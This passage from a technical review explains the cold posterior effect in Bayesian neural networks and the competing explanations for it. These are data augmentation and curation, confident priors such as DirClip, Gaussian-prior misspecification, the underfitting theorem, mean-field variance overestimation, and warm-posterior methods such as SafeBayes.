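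Kapoor and colleagues show that one label creates little confidence under the usual likelihood. Suppose every combination of probabilities for $C$ classes is equally plausible before the model sees a label. After one label, the expected probability of that class is $2/(C+1)$, or about 2% with 100 classes. Tempering the likelihood is like seeing the label $1/T$ times, which raises the expected probability to $(1 + 1/T)/(C + 1/T)$, or 50.5% with 100 classes and $T = 0.01$. A real network's prior is not uniform in this way, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

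Their alternative is to put the belief about noise into the prior. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over sets of class probabilities, with a concentration parameter $\alpha$. All sets are equally likely at $\alpha = 1$, while smaller values favour sets in which some classes have probabilities near zero. Applying it to the predictions on each training image gives

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\prod_{k=1}^{C} p(k \mid x_i, w)^{\alpha - 1}\Big]\, p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

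The factor in square brackets depends on the training images but not on their labels, so it can count as part of the prior. It encodes the belief that each training image clearly belongs to some class. With 100 classes and $\alpha = 0.01$, the expected probability of the observed label is again 50.5%, this time with an ordinary likelihood. The network need not be confident about images outside the training set.

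Kapoor and colleagues tested an approximate version of this model with $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With the standard likelihood, accuracy was highest at $T = 0.001$. With their model, accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature, including $T = 1$, and close to the best the standard likelihood achieved with cooling. They also added label noise to CIFAR-10 and to Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset. The best temperature and the best $\alpha$ both changed with the amount of noise, as expected if both represent a belief about label noise.

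They conclude that augmentation, curation and the prior all cause the effect by making the model overestimate label noise. This would reconcile many of the conflicting experiments. The claim is also broad, because almost anything that stops a classifier from fitting its training labels looks like an overestimate of noise.

### Can a confident prior replace cooling?

Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, found a flaw in this solution. Neither the Dirichlet density nor the network's weights are bounded, so the network can always increase the density by pushing some class probability closer to zero. Applied directly to the weights, the density does not integrate to a finite number, so there is no valid posterior to sample from. Kapoor and colleagues had run into numerical problems and used a Gaussian approximation instead.

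Marek and colleagues show that this approximation amounts to a valid prior combined with a different, quadratic likelihood. When they tested the two parts separately on CIFAR-10, neither matched the accuracy of a cold posterior. The success of Kapoor and colleagues' model is therefore not evidence that a better prior is enough.

Widening the usual Gaussian prior does not work either. Larger weights make the networks drawn from the prior more confident, but Marek and colleagues found that this barely affected the posterior. With augmentation, every posterior at $T = 1$ had low confidence on the training images, whatever the width of the prior. Cooling the posterior could raise confidence to 99% even when networks drawn from the prior gave almost uniform predictions.

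Their solution, DirClip, stops the density from rising as a probability shrinks once the probability's logarithm falls below a cut-off such as −10. This limits the density and makes the posterior valid. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, lowering $\alpha$ raised training accuracy from 88% to 99% and test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, nearly as high as with a cold posterior. Cooling is thus not strictly necessary for high accuracy on augmented data.

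When started from random weights, the sampler worked for $\alpha$ above 0.8, but below that accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing. The DirClip prior favours confident predictions of any class, so if a network initially leans towards a wrong label, the prior can strengthen that error faster than the likelihood corrects it. Marek and colleagues avoided this by starting the sampler from a network that already classified every training image correctly.

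This leaves some doubt about what the experiment measured. On a slice through weight space, the network with the highest density under the DirClip posterior had only 10% training accuracy. A peak in density need not hold much probability, but the good results may still depend on the sampler staying near its starting point. DirClip also gave low test likelihood when Marek and colleagues averaged only a few networks.

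DirClip rewards small probabilities, which is not quite the same as confidence. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and three classes, it gives about 300 times more density to a near-even split between two classes, with almost nothing on the third, than to a prediction of 99% for one class. Marek and colleagues therefore designed a second prior that rewards the largest predicted probability directly:

$$p(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Big(\max_k\, p(k \mid x_i, w)\Big)^{1/T - 1}.$$

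If the network's top choice for an image is the correct label, multiplying this factor by the ordinary likelihood gives $p(y_i \mid x_i, w)^{1/T}$, which is the cold likelihood. The two differ only on images that the network gets wrong, and they converge as $T$ approaches zero. A cold likelihood is therefore close to an ordinary likelihood combined with a prior belief that every training image has a clear label.

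This prior is unusable in practice because it creates a local peak wherever a network is confidently wrong. In one example from Marek and colleagues, such peaks should hold less than 0.0001% of the probability, but up to half the samples could get stuck there. The cold likelihood has no such peaks because it always pulls towards the correct label. Marek and colleagues therefore still recommend cooling as the practical option when the model is misspecified.

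## Is the prior, underfitting or approximate inference to blame?

Even without data augmentation or curated labels, a poor prior or a crude approximation to the posterior can probably cause a cold posterior effect. Underfitting is a different kind of explanation, because it describes what the faults that cause the effect have in common.

### One suspected cause at a time

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior in the Cold Posterior Effect*, tried to produce the effect with each suspected cause separately. They used Wenzel and colleagues' SG-MCMC code and a ResNet-20 with a Gaussian prior of variance 1. They ran a separate chain at each of six temperatures between 0.001 and 1, mainly on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (about 73,000 training photographs of house numbers). They measured the effect by dividing the test log-loss at the best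 temperature by the log-loss at $T = 1$. A ratio of 1 means that cooling does not help, and a lower ratio means a stronger effect.

The first experiments used the full datasets without augmentation. $T = 1$ was close to the best temperature on both, even though both were curated. The amount of curation these photographs received was therefore not enough to cause the cold posterior effect by itself.

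A stronger, synthetic form of curation did seem to cause the cold posterior effect. Noci and colleagues trained a small network on part of the SVHN data and used it in place of human labellers. For each remaining image, they drew $S$ labels at random from the network's predicted probabilities and kept the image only if all $S$ labels agreed, as in Aitchison's model. Cooling brought no benefit when they filtered only the training set, but the effect appeared when they filtered the test set in the same way. In Aitchison's artificial data, the effect had also depended on whether the test set was filtered.

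This experiment may not isolate curation. Noci and colleagues present curation as the only cause, but the settings they list include data augmentation. If the list is correct, it is odd that augmentation had no visible effect on the unfiltered test images, because in their next experiment augmentation alone produced the cold posterior effect on both SVHN and CIFAR-10.

Noci and colleagues also repeated Aitchison's test on CIFAR-10H, in which cooling stopped helping once the model saw all of the roughly 50 human labels for each image. They replaced the human labels with the single standard label, spread 10% of its probability over all the classes, and multiplied the log-likelihood by 50. Cooling again gave no benefit. When they went back to the human labels, ten of the roughly 50 per image were enough to make a temperature of 1 or higher the best, and cooling helped only with five or fewer.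 These results support the suspicion raised earlier that the test worked because it strengthened the likelihood.

### Why smaller datasets suggest a bad prior

In their last main experiment, Noci and colleagues trained on random subsets of SVHN, ranging from 4,096 to 32,768 images, without augmentation and with the same number of gradient steps for every size. The cold posterior effect was absent on the full dataset but appeared on the subsets, and it grew stronger as they got smaller.

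This suggests a bad prior because the data contribute $n$ terms to the log-posterior and the prior contributes only one. Halving the dataset therefore roughly doubles the prior's relative influence. If the prior favours bad networks, the damage should be worst when $n$ is small. Aitchison's curation model instead predicts the same best temperature at every dataset size, because people selected the images in a random subset just as carefully as the rest.

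Noci and colleagues call this a strong indication that the prior is at fault, but a likelihood that gives the data too little weight can produce the same pattern. Take the earlier example of estimating a mean with an assumed noise variance of 1 when the true variance is 0.25, and suppose that the true mean was drawn from the prior, a Gaussian with variance 1. With four observations, the posterior mean has an expected squared error of 0.080, and tempering the likelihood to its correct strength lowers this to 0.059. With 100 observations, the two errors are 0.00255 and 0.00249. The benefit of tempering almost vanishes even though the prior is correct, because with this many observations the data largely determine the estimate at either strength. The ratio that Noci and colleagues report measures the benefit of cooling, not the best temperature, so it could move towards 1 on large datasets whether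 the fault lies in the prior or the likelihood.

The pattern also appeared on MNIST and the IMDB film reviews, but there was almost no effect on CIFAR-10, even with small subsets. A prior that is simply bad for photographs would not explain why cooling helped with photographs of house numbers but not with CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles.

A toy experiment gives better evidence against the prior. Noci and colleagues drew points in the plane from two Gaussian clusters with variance 1, centred at $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 20 units to tell the clusters apart. With equally common classes, the true log-odds are $2(x_1 + x_2)$. Two of the network's units can compute this function, so the model class contains the true distribution and the likelihood is correct. The data were not augmented or curated, and the sampler used the full dataset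 at every step. Cooling still improved predictions, and it helped more with fewer points. With 32 points, the class boundary was simpler at $T = 0.01$ than at $T = 1$.

That leaves the prior and any remaining sampling error as explanations. Noci and colleagues suspect that the standard Gaussian prior gives too much weight to complicated functions. Wenzel and colleagues saw nearly the opposite in ResNet-20, where each network drawn from the prior made almost the same prediction for every image. The same Gaussian prior may therefore be bad in different ways for different architectures.

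Noci and colleagues conclude that cold posteriors have no single cause and doubt that a simple fix exists. Their experiments support this well for augmentation, which was sufficient but not necessary to produce the effect. The separate contributions of curation and the prior are harder to establish, for the reasons above.

### Replacing the Gaussian prior

If the Gaussian prior is at fault, a better prior should reduce the benefit of cooling. Fortuin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*. One option is a heavy-tailed prior, which gives large weights more probability than a Gaussian. A weight lies more than five standard deviations from zero about once in 1.7 million draws under a Gaussian, but about once in 1,200 under a Laplace distribution with the same variance. Such priors seem plausible because ordinary training produces heavy-tailed weights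 in fully connected networks.

A better prior does not always make cooling unnecessary. According to Noci and colleagues, heavy-tailed priors improved the predictions of fully connected networks and weakened the cold posterior effect. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, heavy-tailed priors could remove the effect but improved performance less. Priors that correlate the weights improved the performance of convolutional networks but did not seem to reduce the effect. Yijie Zhang's thesis, *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, cites the 2022 version of the same work but describes heavy-tailed priors as ineffective against the effect in convolutional networks.

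Later evidence comes from Bayesian deep Q-learning, where agents with colder posteriors earned higher game scores even without data augmentation. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan trained ordinary Q-learning agents on 18 tasks and found that a Laplace distribution matched the hidden-layer weights much better than a Gaussian did. They then gave the Bayesian agent a Laplace prior with the same standard deviation as the original Gaussian. This significantly improved scores at $T = 1$, although the other settings had been chosen to suit the Gaussian.

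They also fitted a flexible distribution to the trained weights of each layer, excluding weights from the four MinAtar games that they used for testing. With this learned prior, the agent at $T = 1$ improved again and performed almost as well as the agent at $T = 0$ in three of the games. Changing the prior made little difference at $T = 0$. This is good evidence that the Gaussian prior caused much of the gap, because the learned prior came from unrelated tasks and helped mainly where the agent used the whole posterior.

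The same researchers tried to correct the likelihood, which describes the errors in the agent's predictions of future reward. Statistical tests rejected both a Gaussian and a logistic distribution for these errors on every task. When the researchers fitted a likelihood to the errors of a trained agent in each game, $T = 1$ beat $T = 0$ in every game except Asterix, where the agent learned nothing. But all the agents with a fitted likelihood scored far below those with only a learned prior. The researchers suspect that the sharply peaked likelihood made training difficult. The absence of a cold posterior effect therefore doesn't prove that a model is good, a point also raised in the dispute over augmentation.

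Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026) propose a more structured prior in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*. A Dirichlet distribution divides each hidden unit's variance budget among its incoming weights, usually unevenly, so most weights end up near zero and a few can be large. The researchers sampled networks with 16 hidden units on a standard artificial regression problem in which only five of the ten inputs matter. With 100 training points, the typical prediction error was 2.60 under a Gaussian prior and 1.89 under one version of the new prior. With 500 points, the errors were 1.15 and 1.11. A bad prior should do most of its harm on small datasets, as the Gaussian prior did here. The researchers suggest that their prior could also reduce the cold posterior effect, but their main experiments compare priors rather than temperatures.

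In large networks, the posterior of a single weight can look almost identical to its prior, as Kobialka and colleagues found. This might seem to mean that the data have taught the network little, but their simplest example shows otherwise. A network with $M$ hidden units computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m b_m\, x,$$

which is just a straight line through the origin. Suppose the data fix its slope at 1. Each $a_m$ and $b_m$ still has mean zero and nearly its full prior variance. The only trace of the data is a covariance of $1/M$ between the two weights of each unit. With 100 units, each covariance is only 0.01, but together they add up to the slope.

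*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) extends this analysis to unlimited data. The posterior remains spread over the different ways of dividing one unit's contribution among redundant copies. These divisions change the weights but not the function the network computes. A posterior over weights that resembles the prior therefore does not by itself show that the prior is harming predictions.

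### The underfitting theorem

In a 2024 paper that forms a chapter of the thesis, Zhang, Wu, Ortega and Masegosa prove that misspecification causes the cold posterior effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits. Researchers had mostly treated the effect as a sign of misspecification. The paper's authors argue that this explanation is incomplete because a misspecified model can also overfit.

Their theorem concerns posteriors in which only the likelihood is tempered. Let $\beta = 1/\lambda$ be the power of the likelihood, so that $p_\beta(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)^\beta\, p(w)$ and a cold posterior has $\beta > 1$. Two losses matter:

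$$B(\beta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim q}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{p_\beta}\big[p(y \mid x, w)\big]\Big], \qquad G(\beta) = -\frac{1}{n}\, \mathbb{E}_{p_\beta}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big].$$

The test loss $B$ is the expected log-loss of the averaged prediction on new data from the true source $q$. The training loss $G$ is the average log-loss of the individual networks on the training data. Zhang and colleagues say there is a cold posterior effect if $B'(1) < 0$, meaning that raising $\beta$ slightly above 1 lowers the test loss. The posterior underfits if some other distribution over the weights has both a lower training loss and a lower test loss.

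The proof needs one more fact. Differentiating the training loss gives

$$G'(\beta) = -\frac{1}{n}\, \mathrm{Var}_{p_\beta}\big(\log p(D \mid w)\big) \le 0.$$

Raising $\beta$ moves probability towards networks that fit the training data better, so the training loss falls unless all the networks fit equally well. If there is a cold posterior effect, a slight increase in $\beta$ lowers both the training loss and the test loss, which means the ordinary posterior underfits. A posterior that does not underfit therefore has no cold posterior effect, however misspecified the model is.

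For example, in the earlier model of the person who strictly alternates between A and B, the averaged prediction after an even number of choices is 0.5 at every temperature. No other distribution over the model's single parameter gives a lower test loss, so the posterior does not underfit in Zhang and colleagues' sense, and cooling does not change the test loss. Their examples use Bayesian linear regression with exact inference. Cooling helped when the model assumed too much noise, but a warm posterior was best when it assumed too little.

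Tempering the likelihood with $\beta > 1$ can never raise the training loss, so any resulting improvement on test data already counts as a cure for underfitting. The theorem therefore doesn't identify the cause of the underfitting, which could be the prior, the likelihood or augmentation, but it does show that misspecification does not in general call for a colder posterior.

A second result tells us more about when cooling helps. Let $\bar p$ be the posterior after one more example from the true source, averaged over all the examples that might occur. Zhang and colleagues prove that $B'(1)$ is zero exactly when $\bar p$ and the current posterior have the same loss on the original training data. The same calculation also gives the sign:

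$$B'(1) = n\,\big[G(\bar p) - G(1)\big],$$

where $G(\bar p)$ is the training loss under $\bar p$. Slight cooling helps if one new example would, on average, improve the fit to the old ones. If new data really followed the model's current predictions, the average updated posterior would equal the current one and the derivative would be zero. A cold posterior effect therefore means that real data would push the posterior further towards networks that fit the existing data than the model itself expects.

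Zhang and colleagues tested these ideas on small image networks. With an extremely narrow prior (a standard deviation of 0.0005), a network trained on handwritten digits fitted its training data badly and showed a strong cold posterior effect. With a standard deviation of 1, the effect was much weaker, and a larger network weakened it further. They also tried augmentation that scrambled the pixels of the training images. Cooling reduced the average test loss of the individual networks under ordinary augmentation but increased it with the scrambled copies. Augmentation thus seems to create a need for cooling only when the altered copies carry information about real images.

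The result for larger networks contradicts Wenzel and colleagues, who found that the best temperature fell as networks grew. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of tempering. Wenzel and colleagues cooled the whole posterior, which also sharpens the prior and can pull the weights away from values that fit the data. Cooling this way does not necessarily lower the training loss, so the theorem does not directly cover the experiments in which they named the cold posterior effect.

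### Is a cold posterior really an ordinary one?

Zhang and colleagues also claim that every tempered posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different likelihood and prior. For a classifier, we can rescale the tempered probabilities so that they add up to 1 and collect the leftover factors:

$$p_\beta(w \mid D) \propto \underbrace{\Big[p(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} Z_\beta(x_i, w)\Big]}_{\text{new prior}}\; \prod_{i=1}^{n} \underbrace{\frac{p(y_i \mid x_i, w)^\beta}{Z_\beta(x_i, w)}}_{\text{new likelihood}}, \qquad Z_\beta(x, w) = \sum_{k} p(k \mid x, w)^\beta.$$

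The factors $Z_\beta$ cancel, so this is an identity. With $\beta > 1$, the new likelihood is more confident than the old one, and the new prior favours networks that make confident predictions on the training inputs. This prior depends on those inputs but not on their labels.

Zhang and colleagues' proposal resembles an earlier one by Wilson and Izmailov, who wanted to explain the temperature by changing only the likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues rejected that earlier proposal because the total $Z_\beta$ depends on the weights, so dividing by it changes the posterior. Zhang and colleagues accept this dependence and move the total into the prior. The two mathematical claims are compatible because changing the likelihood and the prior together can explain the temperature, even though changing the likelihood alone cannot.

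The new prior may not express a belief that anyone would hold. In the earlier two-class example with $T = 1/2$, which is $\beta = 2$ here, the total was 0.82 for a confident prediction and 0.5 for an even one. If one network is that confident on every training image and another always predicts 0.5, each image multiplies the prior odds in favour of the confident network by 1.64. With 100 images, the factor is about $3 \times 10^{21}$ before any labels are taken into account, and another 100 images would square it. A modeller may have good reason to expect clear labels, but it is hard to see why collecting more unlabelled photographs should strengthen that expectation so much.

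The equivalence also covers only the posterior over weights. Someone who believed the new likelihood would also use it to predict new labels, turning the network's 0.9 into $0.81/0.82 = 0.988$. People who use cold posteriors normally average the original probabilities, as Zhang and colleagues do in their definition of the test loss, so the result is not the posterior predictive of the substitute model. The title of their paper calls cold posteriors "a fully Bayesian method", which is true of the posterior over weights but not of the predictions.

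### When the approximation is too uncertain

In all the explanations so far, the problem lies in some part of the model. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, show that cooling can help even when the model is exactly right. Mean-field inference is a common form of variational inference that approximates the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight. It has a reputation for understating uncertainty, and it does make the distribution over the weights too narrow, but its predictions can still be too uncertain.

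Odgers and colleagues analyse Bayesian linear regression, where they can compare the approximation with the exact posterior. The prior and the noise level are correct. If the exact posterior has covariance $\Sigma$, the mean-field approximation has the right mean and gives weight $j$ the variance

$$d_j = \frac{1}{(\Sigma^{-1})_{jj}}.$$

This is the variance the weight would have if we already knew all the others.

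Suppose there are two weights with prior variance 1, and the two inputs are equal in every training example. The data then determine the sum of the weights but give no information about their difference. For a certain amount of data,

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 11 & 10 \\ 10 & 11 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For a test input of length 1 in the direction of the training data, the exact variance of the prediction, excluding noise, is $1/21 = 0.048$. In the exact posterior, if one weight is too high, the other is probably too low, so their errors mostly cancel in the sum. The mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent, so their errors cannot cancel in this way, and the variance is $1/11 = 0.091$. At right angles to the data, the exact variance is still 1, but the mean-field variance is again 0.091.

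The table compares this case with one where the same amount of information is spread evenly over 1,024 weights. The last column gives the temperature at which the mean-field variance equals the exact variance.

| Weights | Test direction | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Correct temperature |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | Along the data | 0.048 | 0.091 | 0.52 |
| 2 | At right angles | 1 | 0.091 | 11 |
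| 1,024 | Along the data | 0.048 | 0.981 | 0.049 |
| 1,024 | At right angles | 1 | 0.981 | 1.02 |

In a correctly specified model with 1,024 weights, mean-field inference keeps 98% of the prior variance even where the data are informative. Cooling the whole posterior leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies every variance by $T$, so at $T = 0.049$ predictions along the data match those of the exact posterior.

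Odgers and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression in which all weights have the same prior variance. Averaged over the training inputs, the mean-field predictive variance is never lower than the exact one. They also show that overestimates in some directions must accompany underestimates in others, so the best temperature depends on where the test inputs lie. On real regression datasets with 500 fixed basis functions, a temperature below 1 brought the approximation closest to the exact posterior when the test data resembled the training data. Test data unlike the training data always required a higher temperature, often above 1.

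This can't explain the results of Wenzel and colleagues, who used SG-MCMC rather than mean-field inference. It may help explain why papers on variational inference often reduced the weight of the term that keeps the approximation near the prior. The evidence for neural networks is preliminary. Odgers and colleagues trained two networks on a simple curve, and the one with 512 units per layer was much less certain around the training data than the one with 16. They did not compare either network with an exact posterior.

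Most of those variational papers tempered only the likelihood, which also changes the mean. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026) studies the consequences in a network with one hidden layer of $M$ units and no nonlinearity. As in the example of Kobialka and colleagues, the exact posterior can encode information from the data in many small covariances, but mean-field inference sets all of these to zero. If the network is wide enough, the mean and variance of its predictions return to their prior values.

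Zhang and Randrianarisoa asked how cold the likelihood must be to undo this as the network grows. The temperature must fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$ to recover the mean of the exact posterior, and in proportion to $1/M$ to recover the variance. For a network with $M = 10{,}000$ units, these temperatures are roughly 0.01 and 0.0001, up to constants that depend on the data. In the limit of large width, no schedule of this form recovers both, because at the temperature that corrects the variance, the mean is already the ordinary least-squares prediction, which the prior does not influence.

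## Should a misspecified posterior be warmed or cooled?

Statisticians who study misspecification usually recommend a warm posterior, while neural networks often predict best with a cold one. Both can be right, because the best temperature depends on whether the model understates or overstates the noise in the data, and on whether the user wants one good model or a good average of many. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* points out that warming helped in the statisticians' examples even with exact inference, so approximate sampling can't explain the disagreement.

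The statisticians temper only the likelihood, raising it to a power $\eta$ that they call the learning rate. In the earlier notation $\eta = 1/\lambda$, so a learning rate of 0.5 is a likelihood temperature of 2.

### A classifier that the posterior never finds

The argument for warming rests partly on a proof that a posterior can stay on bad models forever. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford construct a task in which a fair coin decides each label and there are infinitely many classifiers, each of which outputs its own yes-or-no feature of the input. To apply Bayes' rule, they make the common assumption that a classifier has the same chance of error on every input.

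Suppose the one good classifier is wrong on 20% of examples and all the others are wrong on 30%. The others are all correct on 40% of the examples, and each guesses at random on the remaining 60%. The assumption of a constant error rate is then false, because when the others all agree, you can tell from their predictions whether the good classifier is wrong.

A bad classifier gets all $m$ training examples right with probability $2^{-0.6m}$. Since the list is infinite, some bad classifier will do so, and the first one is typically near position $2^{0.6m}$. Grünwald and Langford use priors that fall slowly along the list, so this lucky classifier has a prior probability of roughly $2^{-0.6m}$. Its likelihood is 1. The good classifier has a fixed prior probability, but its errors reduce its likelihood to about $2^{-0.722m}$, where 0.722 is the entropy in bits of a 20% chance. The odds in favour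 of the lucky classifier are therefore about $2^{0.122m}$, or 4,700 to one after 100 examples. A larger dataset rules out this classifier, but another one further down the list will fit that dataset perfectly.

In general, if the best classifier has error rate $\mu$, the Bayesian prediction can have an error rate of up to half the entropy of $\mu$, however much data there is. The gap is largest at $\mu = 20\%$, where the Bayesian prediction can be wrong 36% of the time. Averaging many bad classifiers doesn't help, because they all guess at random on the hard examples. The data do contain enough information to find the good classifier, since Grünwald and Langford show that another method, which minimises an upper bound on the error rate, succeeds.

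Warming can fix this example. At $\lambda = 1.5$ the good classifier's tempered likelihood is about $2^{-0.48m}$, while the lucky classifier still has a prior of $2^{-0.6m}$, so the odds favour the good classifier increasingly as the data accumulate.

### Linear regression with uneven noise

That construction is artificial, so *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (in its 2017 version) tests for the same failure in ordinary regression. Grünwald and van Ommen average over 51 linear models, which use between 0 and 50 inputs. Every model assumes Gaussian noise with constant variance. This assumption holds in the control experiment, where the output depends on the first four inputs, each with a coefficient of 0.1, and the noise variance is 1/40.

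In the misspecified experiment, a coin flip makes about half the observations "easy", meaning that every input and the output are exactly zero. The other observations have a noise variance of 1/20, which keeps the average at 1/40. The best model in the class has the right four inputs, the right coefficients and a variance of 1/40. The class therefore contains the true regression function, and only the noise model is wrong. The easy points lie exactly on the true function.

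The ordinary posterior did very well in the control experiment and badly in the other. There, it favoured models with far too many inputs, made large errors, and greatly underestimated their size. It eventually recovered, but needed far more data with 100 possible inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it would never recover with infinitely many, though they do not prove it.

They call the cause hypercompression. At an easy point all the inputs are zero, so a model's prediction depends only on its intercept, and complicated models that disagree strongly elsewhere can agree there. Their average is confident at the easy points and uncertain at the others, much like the real data. No single model with constant noise can do this. The averaged prediction can then have a lower log-loss than the best available model, even though the models being averaged are poor. In one run, after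 about 90 observations, it had a lead that had probability below $e^{-30}$ under the model and prior.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. The problem shrinks if the easy points have a little scatter. With another standard prior, the ordinary posterior worked with 50% easy points but failed with somewhat more. Grünwald and van Ommen also cite experiments by Rianne de Heide, who found the same overfitting in data on temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London.

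Zhang and Nalisnick (2021), in *On the Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Neural Networks*, found the same inconsistency in Bayesian neural networks sampled with HMC, but not in those fitted with variational inference. Variational inference is the cruder method, and it may have avoided the inconsistency because it cannot represent the many complicated functions that hypercompression needs. In the simplified networks that Zhang and Randrianarisoa analyse, at most one hidden unit in the best mean-field approximation has weights with nonzero means. The success of variational inference would then be weak evidence for Bayesian updating, particularly since *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave like Bayesian Models?* reports that variational inference and other common approximations forget old data when new data arrive in stages.

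### How SafeBayes chooses a temperature

Grünwald and van Ommen explain why a warm posterior can settle on the best available model when the ordinary one does not. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters of that model and $q$ the true source. Suppose $\eta$ is small enough that

$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\left(\frac{p(y \mid x, \theta)}{p(y \mid x, \theta^*)}\right)^{\eta}\right] \le 1 \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

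We can then define a new model for each $\theta$ by multiplying the true density $q(x, y)$ by the ratio inside the expectation. The condition ensures that each new model's total probability is at most 1, and any missing probability can go to an outcome that never occurs. At $\theta = \theta^*$ the ratio is 1, so the new class contains the true density. Applying ordinary Bayes' rule to the new class gives exactly the tempered posterior of the old one, because $q$ and $p(y \mid x, \theta^*)$ do not depend on $\theta$ and cancel. The convergence theorems for correct models therefore apply.

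For a Gaussian mean with an assumed noise variance $s^2$ and a true variance $\sigma^2$, the condition becomes $\lambda \ge \sigma^2/s^2$, which requires warming when the model understates the noise. In the earlier example of 100 measurements, the true standard deviation was twice the assumed one, so $\lambda$ must be at least 4, and at $\lambda = 4$ the posterior has the correct width. If the model overstates the noise, the condition permits cooling, including the cooling to $\lambda = 0.25$ that corrected the posterior when the true noise variance was a quarter of the assumed one.

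In the regression experiment, the informative points have twice the noise variance of the best available model. If we hold the model's variance at that value, the condition requires $\lambda \ge 2$.

In practice nobody knows $q$, so the SafeBayes method estimates the temperature from data. For each candidate $\eta$, it goes through the observations in order. It computes the tempered posterior from the first $i-1$ observations, draws a single model from it, and records the expected log-loss of that model on observation $i$. It then chooses the $\eta$ with the lowest total:

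$$\hat\eta = \arg\min_{\eta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p_\eta(\cdot \mid D_{i-1})}\big[-\log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\big],$$

where $D_{i-1}$ contains the first $i-1$ observations. The more obvious score would average the models' probabilities before taking the logarithm. That score rewards hypercompression and tends to select $\eta$ close to 1, which leaves the problem in place. SafeBayes scores models one at a time, so a group of bad models gets no credit for having a good average.

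Grünwald and van Ommen tried 25 temperatures from $\lambda = 1$ to $\lambda = 256$. In a version of the experiment with polynomial curves and 100 observations, SafeBayes chose a temperature of about 2.5. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many observations as in the control to reach the same error. Half the observations in the main experiment carried almost no information, so no method could have done much better. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than the ordinary posterior.

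SafeBayes can't show that cooling would help, because it only tries temperatures of 1 or higher. It also has to recompute the posterior for every observation and every temperature, which is impractical for large networks. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in their supplementary material that SafeBayes can't fix some problems caused by misspecification.

### One good model or a good average

SafeBayes is designed to produce a posterior that concentrates on the best single model. In regression, this gives accurate average predictions and a reliable estimate of their typical error. But in the 2014 version of their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen say that standard Bayes is fine for someone who only wants a low log-loss. Researchers studying cold posteriors usually judge the averaged prediction by its log-loss or accuracy, so their measure of success often differs from that of SafeBayes.

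Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, goes further and argues that concentration on the best single model is itself the problem. The argument starts from a fact that Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, trace back to 1975. The ordinary posterior is the distribution $Q$ over parameters that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}\big[-\log p(D \mid \theta)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \text{prior}).$$

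The first term dominates once there is enough data. It is the average log-loss of the individual models, not the log-loss of their averaged prediction. Masegosa proves that a posterior concentrated on the best single model gives the best averaged prediction only if no average of models beats that model.

This condition fails for the fair coin modelled with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. Either model alone has an average log loss of 0.916 nats per toss, but an even mixture of the two has a loss of 0.693 nats, the lowest possible value.

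Warming helps here. The table again assumes 1,000 tosses with 32 more heads than tails.

| Temperature | Weight on the 0.8 model | Predicted probability of heads | Expected log-loss (nats) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.916 |
| 10 | 0.988 | 0.793 | 0.903 |
| 32 | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.763 |
| 100 | 0.609 | 0.565 | 0.702 |
| 1,000 | 0.511 | 0.507 | 0.693 |

Warming keeps both models in use here, whereas in the regression experiment it made the posterior concentrate. SafeBayes cannot detect this benefit, because a single model drawn from the posterior has an average loss of 0.916 nats at every temperature. No fixed temperature makes the posterior converge, either. The expectation in the condition above is $\tfrac{1}{2}(4^\eta + 4^{-\eta})$, which is greater than 1 for every positive $\eta$.

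Masegosa's solution is to change what the posterior minimises. A tighter bound on the loss of the averaged prediction subtracts a term for how much the models' probabilities vary:

$$\text{loss of the average} \;\le\; \text{average loss} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\theta \sim Q}\big(p(x \mid \theta)\big)}{2 \max_\theta p(x \mid \theta)^2}\right].$$

For an even mixture of the two coins, the last term is $0.09/(2 \times 0.64) = 0.070$, so the bound is 0.846 nats. This is well above the true loss of 0.693, but both are lowest at the even mixture. Minimising a version of this bound computed from data therefore favours posteriors that keep models that disagree. In Masegosa's regression example, where the model assumes too little noise, the new posterior spreads out the intercept until the averaged prediction is about as wide as the data.

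This account explains why a misspecified posterior can be too narrow, but not the cold posterior effect. Cooling usually makes the models more alike, which Masegosa's bound penalises. It can still reduce the loss of the model average if the individual models improve enough to outweigh the reduced variety. This is consistent with the underfitting theorem, under which cooling the likelihood helps only if the ordinary posterior underfits the data.

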